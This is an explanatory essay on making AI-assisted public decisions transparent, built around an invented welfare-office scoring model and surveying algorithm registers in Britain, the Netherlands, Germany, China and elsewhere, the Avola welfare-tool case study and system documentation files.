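# Making AI-assisted public decisions transparent

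## What it means for an AI-assisted public decision to be transparent

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to advise officials who decide on benefits, child protection, sentencing and policy. The software may estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, pick out families for a social worker to visit, or sort public comments on a draft rule. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites 3,611 uses of AI in US federal agencies' 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". Where a person still makes or approves the decision, the arrangement is a human-AI decision system. The official is the person in the public body who decides, such as a caseworker or a judge, and the affected person is the person the decision is about.

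Legislators, courts and campaigners ask that AI-assisted public decisions be transparent. *AI and transparency* (Aula and Erkkilä, 2024) notes that transparency is the most common principle in ethical guidelines for AI, but including it in a guideline does not settle its purpose. Some people who ask for transparency want to read source code, some want a letter they can understand, and others want the name of whoever is to blame.

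### A welfare office

An invented example helps distinguish these demands. A welfare office receives 10,000 applications a year. A statistical model bought from a private company scores each one from 0 to 100. The 1,000 that score 70 or more go to a caseworker for a closer check, and the other 9,000 go through routine processing. The caseworker reads the documents, may ask for more, and grants or refuses the benefit. A language model (software that generates text) then drafts the decision letter, and the caseworker signs it.

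One applicant works irregular shifts and has moved house twice in a year. Her application scores 74, the caseworker refuses it, and the letter says she did not sufficiently document her income. That is one reason for the refusal, but there are others from earlier in the process.

The office wanted fewer wrong payments. The company needed something it could count, so it chose to have the score predict overpayments that earlier investigators had found. This left out underpayments, which are also wrong payments, so the model picks out only people who might receive too much. The cutoff is 70 because the staff can check 1,000 applications a year, and the top 1,000 score 70 or higher. With twice the staff, the cutoff would be lower, even if the applicants were exactly the same. Any record of these choices is in a contract or the minutes of a purchasing meeting.

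The model learned from past investigations, but investigators never checked most applications, and those are recorded as clean. If investigators used to check people with irregular work more closely, they found more errors among them, and the model now gives shift workers a higher score as a result, even though nobody at the office decided to suspect them. The model also combines perhaps sixty inputs, some of which matter only together. For example, a change of address may count for little unless income also varies. The caseworker sees none of this, only a score of 74.

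The caseworker sees the score before he opens the file. He may believe he would have accepted the same payslips from an applicant who scored 20, but he cannot test this by judging the file again as if he had never seen the score. If asked for his reasons, he will sincerely cite the payslips. The language model then turns his brief notes into a fluent paragraph about insufficient documentation. A caseworker could well have had that reason, but whether this one did depends on how closely he read the draft before he signed it.

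A decision that a caseworker makes using a model's score may have reasons that neither his account nor the model's calculations fully show. The caseworker does not know how much the score influenced him, and the model's calculations end before he reads the score. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, considers a benefit refusal of this kind and observes that an explanation of the single case may reveal neither bias in the data nor the influence of private vendors. The applicant could receive an accurate explanation of the final step without learning what shaped the earlier ones.

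### Transparency and its neighbours

*Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) defines transparency as a state of affairs in which relevant and understandable information about some thing X is available and accessible to an audience A, and is sufficient for A's purpose P. This definition requires specifying who needs the information and for what purpose, which most calls for transparency fail to do. Suppose the office publishes the model's source code. This does not help a refused applicant who cannot read code to contest the refusal. It may be sufficient for an auditor looking for a programming mistake, but it would not do much for one looking for discrimination. As *Transparent to whom?* (Kemper and Kolkman, 2019) points out, discrimination is seldom written into the code as a rule and can emerge as the model learns from data.

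Hayes and colleagues also distinguish transparency from openness, which is an attitude. An office can be open and still leave its applicants uninformed, and the public can learn a lot about a secretive office from a leak. A disclosure, meaning the information a public body publishes or hands over about a system, is therefore a means to transparency but does not guarantee it.

An explanation is narrower than transparency. It is an account of why a system or an official reached a particular output or decision, and it can be partial or false. Interpretability is a property of the model. A person can follow an interpretable model from input to output, as with a points table that adds ten for a missing payslip. If the office keeps that table secret, it has an interpretable model but no transparency. An office that buys a model nobody can follow can still disclose the model's purpose, its error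 rates and the wording of the contract.

Accountability is a relation between people in which one must answer for a decision and another can impose consequences. Caputo, a legal scholar, places scrutability between transparency and accountability. He uses the term for how tractable government action is for those who must oversee, contest and take part in it. He treats scrutability as a precondition for accountability and divides it into two kinds. A decision has decisional scrutability when outsiders can understand the reasons, evidence, assumptions and tradeoffs behind it, and responsibility scrutability when they can identify the official or institution that answers for it.

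An explanation of a decision doesn't always establish who is responsible for it. The applicant's lawyer might reconstruct every input to the score of 74 and still find the office blaming the company, the company blaming the office's specification, and both blaming the caseworker who signed. Smith calls this the problem of "many hands" and adds that trade secrecy makes it worse. Conversely, the caseworker's signature identifies a responsible person but doesn't explain his decision.

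*Transparency ≠ Accountability*, from Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, is harsher. It calls algorithmic transparency a false hope that obscures the politics at stake. This criticism is fair when an office publishes its code and thinks that is enough, but it is weaker against the wider idea of transparency. The decision to look for overpayments and ignore underpayments is as political as anything in the example, and people can't dispute it in public until they know about it.

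### Three sources of opacity

The standard account of why these systems are opaque comes from the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who identified three sources of opacity in 2016. Aula and Erkkilä draw on it to show that different kinds of opacity call for different interventions. The first source is secrecy, where an organisation hides how a system works to protect a product or to stop people from gaming it. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people lack the skills to read a model even when they have access to it. The third is a mismatch between machine learning and human reasoning. A learned model does arithmetic on very many interdependent values, which need not correspond to any concept a person would use in giving a reason.

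Removing one source of opacity exposes the next. If a court orders the company to hand over its model, the model is no longer secret, but the applicant's lawyer cannot read it. A statistician can, but may still be unable to explain why sixty inputs produced a result of 74. Disclosure duties address secrecy, and training or expert help addresses the lawyer's lack of expertise. When even an expert cannot explain the result, the office must choose a simpler model or rely on approximate methods of explanation. Hayes and colleagues add an earlier obstacle, which is that people never learn that a system is in use. A public register of such systems addresses this.

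United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* concedes that human institutions are opaque too. It argues that people can question a flawed human judgement, appeal it and, with persistence, overturn it, while ordinary means of redress can't keep up with a biased algorithm in a system that makes millions of decisions a day. Scale does matter, because a prejudiced caseworker harms the people on his own list, while a badly chosen target affects all 10,000 applicants. But the contrast is less sharp when an official makes the final decision, since the applicant can still question the caseworker, though he can answer only for his own part.

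### Disclosure without readers

Suppose the office now publishes 300 pages of technical documentation and complies with every rule. Heald (2022), in *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency*, would call this nominal transparency, because the office appears to comply with laws and standards but obstacles to understanding keep the information from reaching its audience. Transparency is effective only when the audience can access, understand and use the information. Heald, who works on public finance, draws the two kinds as curves over time. Both rise at first, then nominal transparency keeps rising while effective transparency peaks and falls. He calls the gap between them the transparency illusion. Organisations learn to report in the approved way and score better on transparency indices, while readers get more information than they can absorb. Organisations may even overload readers deliberately.

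Caputo gives an example of how this builds up. The US government's revision of its air quality standard for fine particles changed one number, but it took three years, drew 700,000 comments, and ended in a 200-page preamble to what the statute calls a "concise general statement". Courts and legislators had added each procedural layer to make agencies easier to check, but together the layers form a system that few outsiders can follow.

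Heald also distinguishes transparency about events, meaning results, from transparency about process, and within process he separates procedures from operations. A university is transparent about procedures if it publishes its rules for marking examinations, and about operations if it publishes the marks that each examiner gave to each script. The welfare office can likewise publish the rule that scores of 70 or more lead to a check, but the applicant cannot learn from that rule what happened to her own file. Heald warns, however, that examiners who expect operational disclosure may mark more mechanically. Similarly, a caseworker who knows that his superiors will read about every departure from the score may well depart from it less often, which would weaken the human check that the office advertises. This risk is a reason to be careful about who reads the file and when, but it hardly justifies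 having no file.

*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) sets a more demanding standard. Under this standard, transparency is meaningful when it relates to the lived experience of the people concerned, is actionable, and is technically possible to produce. Information relates to lived experience when it concerns what matters to the people subject to decisions, in a form they can read without being overwhelmed. The refused applicant wants to know about her payslips and her rent, which a chart of the model's overall accuracy does not cover.

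Information is actionable when people can use it to bring about change. Murray-Rust and colleagues name several ways this can happen: a formal mechanism that compels the organisation to act, damage to its reputation, the freedom to leave for another service, a chance to correct one's data, and a role in redesigning the service. Welfare applicants have no other office to apply to, so they have to rely mostly on the right to correct and to appeal.

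Some accounts are technically impossible to produce with present methods. Murray-Rust and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will give a precise account of which inputs or parameters led a language model to choose a particular word, a limit that applies directly to the drafted letter. Other accounts are possible in principle, but privacy law or a vendor's contract forbids them, or the office lacks the staff to prepare them. Whether a mechanism meets the three conditions depends on which group is using it and in what setting. For instance, many individual citizens find freedom of information requests opaque, but a determined campaign group can use them well.

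### Who needs to see what

A single disclosure is therefore not enough. Journalists, ombudsmen, auditors, researchers and campaign groups act as intermediaries, examining the office's disclosures on the public's behalf. In the example, the needs are roughly as follows.

| Audience | What it needs to see | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | That a score played a part, which data about her the office used, why it refused, how to appeal | Contesting the decision |
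| Official | What the score predicts, how often it is wrong and for whom | Finding errors before they become decisions |
| Intermediary | Scores and outcomes across all 10,000 applications, test results, the contract | Finding errors that no single case shows |
| Court | The reasons in this case, the evidence behind them, who decided and under what power | Reviewing legality and assigning responsibility |
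| Legislature | The goal, the cost, the threshold, the results for the whole population | Legitimacy: whether the office should run such a system at all |

Public bodies most easily overlook the gap between the affected person and the intermediary. If the caseworkers refuse 300 of the 1,000 applications they check, and 200 of those 300 come from shift workers, a refused shift worker could receive a flawless explanation of her own case and never suspect that most refusals went to people like her. Murray-Rust and colleagues report a parallel from research on how online platforms moderate posts, where an explanation can serve the person in a single case, but only someone with access to data on a great many decisions can detect bias.

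Courts have a particular need for stated reasons. *The Problem of Opacity* (2020) explains that in common-law systems only the legal basis of a judgment binds lower courts. Higher courts also check that basis for mistakes. Without it, even a correct judgment gives lower courts nothing to follow and higher courts nothing to check. The paper discusses *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a sentence passed by a judge who had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the chance of reoffending.

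Legitimacy depends on whether an institution has given the public adequate grounds for its use of power over them. This differs from trust, since people can trust an institution that has given them no such grounds. Aula and Erkkilä see a tension between seeking trust and seeking accountability, because a policy that seeks trust aims at popular acceptance and wider use of AI, and accountability may require hindering both. Whether disclosure raises trust is a question for experiments.

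### Good intentions are not evidence

Offices tend to describe their systems by what they hope to achieve, and readers tend to mistake this for a description of what the systems do. COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, which suggests a tool for keeping people out of prison. Readers cannot tell from that name whether the tool treats Black and white defendants alike. Hayes and colleagues recount that the news organisation ProPublica found it 77% more likely to flag Black defendants than white ones as at higher risk of future violent crime; the company disputed the analysis.

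A stated purpose may not be the real one. Heald writes that for more than 25 years the UK Treasury said it used public-private partnerships because they gave better value for money. But in May 2018 the chief executive of the civil service told a parliamentary committee that the key motivation was to keep liabilities off the balance sheet. Efficiency also doesn't show that a system serves the public. Smith mentions a British tool for triaging suspected sham marriages that considerably reduced staff numbers and initial processing times. Those reductions are good evidence that the tool saved money, but they don't show whether it picked out the right couples.

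The welfare office could test whether its model helps find wrong payments by having caseworkers check the 1,000 highest-scoring applications and 1,000 drawn at random, without knowing which are which. If they find wrong payments in 200 of the first group and 180 of the second, the model has added very little, even if the office sincerely wanted to protect public funds.

### Seeing and knowing

The communication scholar Mike Ananny and the AI researcher Kate Crawford have argued that making all of this information public might still not help, because people can see a system without understanding it. Murray-Rust and colleagues summarise the argument as an attack on three assumptions about transparency. The first is that seeing a thing means understanding it. The second is that a system will stay the same while people inspect it, when the company may update the model next month. The third is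 that the people inspecting a system are free of its power, when an applicant who asks to see her file has rent to pay and depends on the office that keeps it. Visibility can also do harm, by weakening the people it exposes or by giving false confidence in a system too complex to grasp. Ananny and Crawford would rather have people examine the organisations and relations that make up a system than only its code.

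Some cases support them. Kemper and Kolkman cite the Red River flood in the United States, where officials misread a model's outputs and wrongly assumed that the dikes were high enough. But Kemper and Kolkman conclude that disclosure needs a critical audience, people with the interest and the ability to examine an algorithm and challenge it. Without such an audience there is no accountability, and open access alone will not create one. Even with a critical audience, they expect pronounced limits on how much anyone can see.

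Murray-Rust and colleagues describe a case that illustrates this reply. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, kept its workers from sharing information about the people who commissioned jobs. Researchers built Turkopticon, which showed workers how those people behaved, so the workers could act together to get better work. The information was simple, and it reached people who could use it the same day. This reply is compatible with most of Ananny and Crawford's premises and differs only over whether they make disclosure useless. Under it, transparency depends on whether readers can act on a document, not just on what the document contains, so a public body that wants credit for transparency has to be able to name someone who can act on what it publishes.

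The philosopher Joel Walmsley goes further, arguing in work that Murray-Rust and colleagues discuss that people can contest a decision without fully understanding how it came about. The refused applicant can produce a missing payslip without knowing statistics. But she has to know that a score sent her file to the caseworker before she can ask anyone to check the score. An applicant who gives up when the office demands yet another document never receives a refusal to contest.

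## Publishing which systems are in use

Governments usually disclose the AI or algorithmic systems that public bodies use by listing them in a public register. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reports that by 2024 the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, had mapped 69 active registers worldwide.

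Whoever builds a register has to decide what counts as a system, when a public body must list it, what an entry contains, who checks the entries, and what happens to a body that leaves a system out. Governments have worked mostly on what entries contain, and much less on checking them or dealing with bodies that omit systems.

### What counts as a system

A list limited to "AI systems" can leave out tools that score people or decide who is eligible for a service. The EU's AI Act covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs. In guidelines issued in February 2025, the European Commission classified linear and logistic regression, two standard formulas for adding up weighted inputs, as methods that are not AI. It counted expert systems, which apply hand-written rules, as AI, and acknowledged that nobody can draw up an exhaustive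 list. Peljto and colleagues relay a warning from Soizic Pénicaud and the group IA Ciudadana that, under a narrow reading, rule-based scoring and eligibility tools would go unregistered. Suppose the welfare office's supplier replaced its model with a logistic regression. Applicants would still get scores and the top 1,000 would still go to a caseworker, but the office might not have to register the tool.

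The British government decides which tools to register by how they affect people. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template that public bodies fill in for each "algorithmic tool", a deliberately broad term. Under the official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), a tool is in scope if it significantly influences a decision with a public effect or interacts directly with the public. Software that transcribes handwriting is out of scope when an archive uses it, but may be in scope when an office uses it to read application forms, because errors could harm applicants. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, find that about a tenth of the tools on the UK register are rule-based classifiers, which a register limited to AI might have missed.

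The letter-drafting model in the welfare office is a harder case because it runs after the caseworker has decided and never deals with the applicant directly. An official who read the British test literally could leave it out, but the applicant will build her appeal on the reasons it drafted. A better unit for each entry is the whole decision-making system, as the researcher Murad recommends in work that Peljto and colleagues discuss. The office would then file one entry covering both models, which the British template allows by giving each model its own section.

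The British scope generally excludes tools that officials use only for internal analysis or policymaking. This exclusion matters more now that many officials can use a language model at work. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a freedom of information request to the Ministry of Defence, which leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. A register of tools could hardly fill this gap, because the ministry could list a writing assistant as a single product without identifying the policy papers it had helped to write.

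### When a system goes on the list

Under British guidance, public bodies should publish a record once they pilot or deploy a tool. The guidance encourages them to start drafting it during design, when the facts are easy to collect, but they do not publish the drafts. The Dutch national register, which opened in December 2022, accepts but does not require entries for systems that are not yet in use. Eurocities, a network of European cities, has a standard with seven stages, from planned to retired.

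These differences reflect a disagreement about whether to list planned systems. Lorenz, who wrote a detailed proposal for a German register, would leave them out because the federal government's existing platform was full of them, and only a quarter of its entries were operational. Pénicaud and IA Ciudadana want them listed because people can influence a purchase before the contract is signed and have much less say afterwards. A dated status field would satisfy both sides, as long as nobody publishes a total that combines planned and working systems. Retired systems should also stay on the list, because someone whom an office refused two years ago may still be appealing and need to know what the office was using then.

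Lorenz also proposes that the register keep every past version of an entry with two dates: when a fact became true and when the register recorded it. Suppose the welfare office lowers its cutoff from 70 to 65 on 1 March but doesn't update its entry until 1 June. An applicant who scored 67 in April and read the entry in May would wrongly conclude that her score had not triggered a check of her file. With both dates on record, her adviser can show that the entry was wrong when she read it.

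Without a history of changes, people who see only an agency's current statement about its use of AI cannot tell what has been removed. Australian federal agencies publish such statements, and an independent website, APS AI Tracker, saves successive versions and uses language models to summarise the changes. According to its page *Department of Education*, the department rewrote its statement in April 2026. The department says in the new version that it now maintains a register of AI uses, but it removed its earlier examples of those uses, such as sorting correspondence and reviewing policy, and a commitment that the public would not deal with a chatbot.

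### What an entry contains

The British template has two tiers. Tier 1 is for the general public and needs only a name, a few sentences on what the tool does and why, a web link and a team's email address. Tier 2 is for journalists, campaign groups and other public bodies. It covers the senior official responsible for the tool, the supplier, the previous process and the alternatives considered, how the tool fits into the decision, how people can appeal, the models and their performance, the data, and the risks and impact assessments. Only Tier 1 was public during the pilot, but both tiers are now public by default. According to the guidance, most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information, so most of the work is getting that information from suppliers and other teams.

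The Dutch standard has no field for training data, only a general one for "data", so a reader cannot tell which data the model learned from and which it processes in daily use. Eurocities requires separate fields for the two and adds an optional one on bias. The welfare office would need both, because past investigations may explain its higher scores for shift workers.

A short entry for the welfare office could look like this.

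| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and status | Application risk score and letter drafting. In use since March 2025. |
| Summary for applicants | A computer model scores every application from 0 to 100. If yours scores 70 or more, a caseworker examines it more closely and then decides. |
| Who answers for it | Head of Benefit Decisions; team email address |
| Supplier | A private company built the scoring model and maintains it. |
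| What the score predicts | Overpayments of the kind that past investigators found. It does not predict underpayments. |
| Scale | 10,000 applications a year, of which 1,000 score 70 or more |
| Reason for the cutoff | Staff can check 1,000 applications a year. |
| Data | About sixty inputs, including changes of address and variations in income. The model learned from past investigations, which did not cover most applications. |
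| What the caseworker sees | The score, before opening the file, without reasons for it |
| Second model | A language model drafts the decision letter from the caseworker's notes. The caseworker signs it. |
| Error rate | Not measured. The office will check a random sample of applications by December. |
| Appeal | To the office within one month; the applicant may ask whether a score led to the check. |
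| Withheld | The weight of each input, because applicants could use it to avoid a check |

An office would be tempted to leave out the most useful details, such as that the score ignores underpayments, that the cutoff depends on staffing, and that nobody has measured the error rate. These details help an advice worker ask better questions than a statement that the tool "supports efficient processing" would.

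### Who checks, and what omission costs

In a British government department, a named contact identifies the tools in scope, a lead collects the information for each record, senior staff approve the record, and a central team gives feedback and uploads it. Nobody outside the department checks that the record is accurate. Pi and colleagues describe the system as self-declared, without formal review or penalties, and a department can deploy a tool without registering it.

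The duty rests on policy rather than statute. The government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to use the standard. Its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), published that December, sets out which bodies and tools are covered. Under *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, a department meets its commitment if it publishes records or shows how it plans to. PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025) reports that the guidance governing departments' digital spending now requires compliance with the standard. This could give officials who want funds for a new system a reason to comply, provided that whoever approves the spending checks for the record.

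The government only recommends the standard for the rest of the public sector, according to its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to an information request confirmed that the standard was not mandatory for the police and that forces had submitted two records. One covers a tool that helps officers in Hampshire and Thames Valley grade the risk of further domestic abuse. A citizen cannot tell from these records whether the other forces have no such tools or have chosen not to list them.

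Even bodies that must publish can withhold details, such as on national security grounds. Under the guidance, a partly redacted record with a brief explanation is preferable to no record. Pénicaud and IA Ciudadana would also require bodies to explain every field they leave blank. This would take little effort and would let readers tell whether a body did not run a test or forgot to fill in the field.

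In China, companies that offer public-facing algorithmic services must file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, but the public sees only basic facts such as the name, category, company and purpose. Companies submit a security self-assessment on a form specific to the type of algorithm, and providers of large models add their keyword blocking lists and evaluation test sets. Companies must report changes within ten working days. A company that fails to file can be banned from launching the service, forced to take it down or fined, and in extreme cases the people responsible can face criminal liability. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations in the register by November 2025. They had to compile Word documents that the regulator releases in batches, because the public has no search page.

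The filing system gives the Chinese state a lot of power over companies, though Pi and colleagues doubt that officials can verify such detailed submissions. It would not help a Chinese welfare applicant, since it covers companies' services rather than the government's own decisions. But it shows that a government can impose real consequences for an omission.

### The arrangements side by side

| Arrangement | What it covers | Legal force | Size | Main gap |
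|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK ATRS | Tools of central government and some related bodies that influence decisions or deal with the public | Mandatory policy without penalties | Roughly 80 records by 2025 | Police and local government may stay out |
| Dutch national register | Algorithms of public bodies, including some not yet in use | Voluntary | More than half of municipalities had registered nothing | No field for training data |
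| Eurocities standard | Systems of member cities, from planned to retired | Voluntary | Nine cities took part | Free text throughout, so entries are hard to compare |
| Australian statements | Each agency's use of AI in general | Government policy | One statement per agency | Describes the agency, not each system |
| US federal inventory | Individual uses of AI in federal agencies | Mandatory for agencies | 3,611 uses in 2025, 445 of them high-impact | Counts uses, so one product can appear many times |
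| EU database | High-risk systems under the AI Act | Statute | Not yet available at the time of the 2026 German audit | Police, migration, asylum and border entries are not public |
| Chinese filing system | Companies' public-facing services | Binding rules with penalties | 5,822 entries in November 2025 | The public sees only summaries |

The Australian statements are the least useful of these to an affected person, even when they are informative. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* records that the department greatly expanded its statement in February 2026. The department named tools such as Microsoft Copilot and Otter AI, a transcription service, and stated that it does not use AI in activities that significantly affect individuals. It also published a table of its progress against the government's mandatory requirements, in which most items were still "in development", with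 due dates as late as December 2026. But an agency that did score welfare claims could write a similar statement without identifying the scoring model, because the format doesn't require a list of systems.

The EU database will have the strongest legal basis, but the public will not see the entries for police and border systems, where a wrong decision can deprive people of their liberty or their right to stay.

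### A count needs a total

Governments like to report how many entries a register has. The number says little by itself, because coverage is a fraction:

coverage = systems listed ÷ systems that should be listed

Britain had fewer than ten records in 2022 and roughly eighty by 2025. Eighty records would cover 80% of the tools within the standard's scope if central government used 100 of them, but only 10% if it used 800. The growth in records doesn't show that coverage improved, since the number of tools was growing too.

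Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) explains that each organisation has to map all its tools within the mandatory scope, so departments can know the total. If they published those totals, even without naming the tools, anyone could work out what share of the tools has a published record. In February 2026 the technology minister Ian Murray answered a parliamentary question about whether his department keeps a register of AI systems across government. In his reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), he pointed to the standard and to a "phased mandatory rollout". By his account, the list was still incomplete two years after the government announced the requirement.

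An outsider can estimate how many systems are in use by comparing the register with a second list. Suppose an auditor searches contracts and payment records without looking at the register and finds 50 systems that belong on it, of which 20 have entries. The register then covers about 40% of systems, so if it has 80 entries, about 200 systems are in use (80 ÷ 0.4). This estimate holds only if systems with contracts are as likely to be on the register as systems without them. Tools that staff built themselves have no contract, and if offices are also less likely to register them, the true coverage is below 40%.

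Comparisons between countries are even less reliable. The American inventory is about 45 times as long as the British register, but that ratio doesn't measure their relative transparency. American agencies list uses, most of them of little consequence to the public, while British departments list tools that pass a test of public effect. The high-impact uses, about an eighth of the American total, are a closer match to the British register, but their number depends on which uses the agencies chose to call high-impact.

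### Two German platforms and the Dutch municipalities

Peljto and colleagues show how an outsider can audit a register. They turned Lorenz's proposal into checklists and applied them to two German platforms, using only what any visitor could see. They marked each item as present, absent, partly present or impossible to check from outside. The last mark is useful because it separates a register's failings from the limits of the audit.

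The federal government describes its Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI possibilities") as the central transparency register for the federal administration. It opened in January 2025 with 46 working applications. By May 2026 it listed 320, but only 115 were in use. The other 205 were planned, retired or somewhere in between. Participation is voluntary. The basic descriptions were reasonably good, but the only information on risk was a classification. The fields for data protection assessments were empty, without explanation, for every system the auditors examined. The auditors concluded that the platform mainly helps public bodies exchange knowledge with one another.

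The second platform, Plattform Lernende Systeme, listed 1,305 projects and published nothing about their risks. It exists to promote AI research and industry, so it was unlikely to do well as a register of government systems. Although it is the larger list, it is less useful to someone facing a public decision. Peljto and colleagues admit that their audit's charts give a missing institutional logo the same weight as missing results from a rights assessment. The empty fields are therefore better evidence than the overall scores.

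The Netherlands has one of the more developed national registers, but coverage is poor there too. Nieuwenhuizen's study of Dutch registers, as summarised by Peljto and colleagues, found that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing. It is hard to believe that none of them had algorithms to list, given how many municipalities administer benefits, though some may have had none. The study also found that only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment, and that oversight bodies and campaign groups found the entries of limited use. Registration did, however, make officials think about whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks.

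### What the Avola entry left out

One Dutch city lists a welfare tool in its register and describes it in some detail. de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, used the entry to find out how much people who know what to look for can learn from one. They call the city De Gemeente ("the municipality"). Its register had 18 systems in use and two retired ones. The tool, Avola, is a rule engine developed by a contractor, Bizzomate. It applies the written rules on welfare eligibility to an applicant's data, and a caseworker consults the result before deciding. The entry names the datasets, the articles of law, the caseworker's role and the complaints procedure. It also records two impact assessments by the city, one on data protection and one on fundamental rights.

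Eight people took part: four city employees, two researchers from a municipal ombudsman (who mediates between citizens and the city) and two staff members of campaign groups. The study team interviewed the city employees, drew a preliminary map of Avola and the institutions around it from its register entry and other documents, and held a workshop where the other four participants discussed the register. Six of the eight then joined one of two three-hour mapping workshops. Each received a large paper copy of the map and a worksheet of 11 questions, worked alone for 40 minutes, then compared notes with the others for another 40.

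The researchers merged the six maps and analysed the result with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from industrial safety engineering. An analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as a wrongful refusal of benefits, then maps who controls whom and what information flows back. Next, the analyst looks for actions that could be unsafe, including failures to act, and writes scenarios in which they lead to a loss. The method suits public decisions because it treats an accident as a failure of control across a whole organisation, so it can account for accidents involving a tool that works as designed.

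The city employees added the political chain of command, from the aldermen who commission such systems up to the national parliament. The campaigners asked who had taken part in the impact assessments, when they had taken place, whether they still applied to the current version of the software, and what Avola's incident reports contained. The ombudsman researchers added the least, and one of them said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". They cared more about what happened to a citizen than about how the system worked, and pointed out that the citizen's contact with the caseworker was the only human connection on the map.

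De Troya and colleagues built four scenarios from these contributions, the interviews and the city's internal documents. In the first, Avola works from out-of-date personal data and recommends a refusal. According to the entry, the caseworker makes the final decision, but the entry doesn't describe the conditions in which she decides. She may be short of time, have to justify any departure from Avola's recommendation to quality assurance staff, and trust the tool because it "implements the law". If she misses the error, the city refuses someone who qualifies.

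When that person complains, the complaint goes to her caseworker. The internal rights assessment showed that nobody tracked error rates, so the city may handle each complaint separately and never notice that fifty of them have the same cause. The contractor would then have no reason to correct the rules.

If she turns to the ombudsman, he will want to know whether the software applies the law correctly. The rights assessment mentions "legal tests" before deployment but doesn't describe them, so he cannot judge them. In the last scenario, a campaign group considers going to court and needs evidence. The public entry lists the two assessments only as "FRAIA: Yes; DPIA: Yes", without their findings. A freedom of information request might produce the documents, but the answer to the question about error metrics was that errors are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them, which nobody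 can know without counting them.

The study involved eight people and one tool, and none of the eight were welfare applicants or developers. The scenarios describe what could go wrong, and the researchers found no evidence that the city had violated anyone's rights. But even this small sample is enough to establish that the entry lacked the facts an ombudsman or a campaigner would need to notice these failures. The city could easily add several of these facts by linking to the assessments, dating them, naming the software version they cover, and publishing a count of corrected decisions. Caseworkers' working conditions are much harder to put in a register.

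### Ethics theatre or internal control

Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen call registers "ethics theatre", meaning a visible measure that has little substance and creates a false sense of oversight. Their evidence, as Peljto and colleagues present it, comes from Amsterdam and Helsinki, whose registers covered mostly uncontroversial municipal uses and excluded welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. A city that lists its chatbot but not its fraud model looks open while disclosing little that anyone would want to challenge.

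The Avola study supports part of this charge. Readers told that a caseworker always decides, and shown only a "yes" beside each assessment, would be reassured without being able to see how thin the assessment was. But the city did list a high-risk welfare tool and gave the researchers access to the internal document that embarrassed it, so this was not theatre.

Defenders of registers mainly point to their effect inside government. Nieuwenhuizen calls registration a "meaningful box-ticking exercise", and van Vliet and colleagues report similar findings from six Dutch public organisations. This is plausible, since an official who has to write down a system's legal basis may discover that she doesn't know it. But such reflection doesn't necessarily change decisions. De Gemeente had completed both its register entry and its rights assessment, yet nobody had counted Avola's errors, probably for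 lack of expertise or resources. The argument that registers improve internal control would be much stronger if they recorded what public bodies had changed as a result, such as withdrawing a tool or moving a cutoff.

The criticism and the defence can both be right about the same register. Having to describe their systems may help officials manage them better, while the public gets a false impression of how much it can see. An unpublished inventory would be enough if better management were the only aim. If a government tells citizens that a public register lets them hold it to account, the register has to justify that claim by what it includes, above all the contentious systems. Where a government cannot name a police or border system, it can still publish how many systems it has left out, which body uses them and under which exemption. Journalists could then ask, for example, why a police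 force has withheld six systems.

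## Documenting how a system was built, tested and changed

A register entry is a summary, so the welfare office should keep the evidence behind it in a longer system file. If the office publishes an error rate, an auditor will want to know which applications it tested, which version of the model it ran and who checked the results. The office should start the file when it plans the purchase and keep it current for as long as it uses the system.

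### What belongs in the file

Caputo would require American agencies to keep a file, which he calls a Model and System Dossier, on each AI system they rely on to make rules or decide individual cases. The dossier would be part of the administrative record, the documents a court examines when someone challenges an agency. A system that recommends refusing disability benefits would need extensive documentation, while one that sorts the post would need very little.

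The table covers the main parts of his list. The entries are invented and describe the welfare office after it has checked how good its scores were.

| Part | Entry nobody can check | Entry somebody can check |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and decision role | "Supports caseworkers" | Predicts overpayments. A caseworker sees the score before opening the file and decides every application that scores 70 or more. |
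| Data sources | "Historical records" | 40,000 past applications. Investigators checked 6,000; the model treats the rest as clean. |
| Errors by group | "High accuracy" | 200 of 1,000 flagged applications contained a wrong payment: 30 of 300 from shift workers, 170 of 700 from everyone else. |
| Tests for failure | "Extensively tested" | Staff entered 50 sound applications with one payslip missing. Twelve scored 70 or more. |
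| Monitoring | "Monitored continuously" | Each quarter caseworkers check 200 unflagged applications. More than ten wrong payments lead to a review of the model. |
| Versions | "Regularly updated" | Version 2.3 replaced 2.2 on 4 May. Results for both on the same test applications are attached. |
| Person responsible | "The project team" | The Head of Benefit Decisions, who approves updates and can switch the model off. |

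An overall rate is not enough because it can hide differences between groups. Flags were right 20% of the time overall, but 10% of the time for shift workers and 24% for everyone else.

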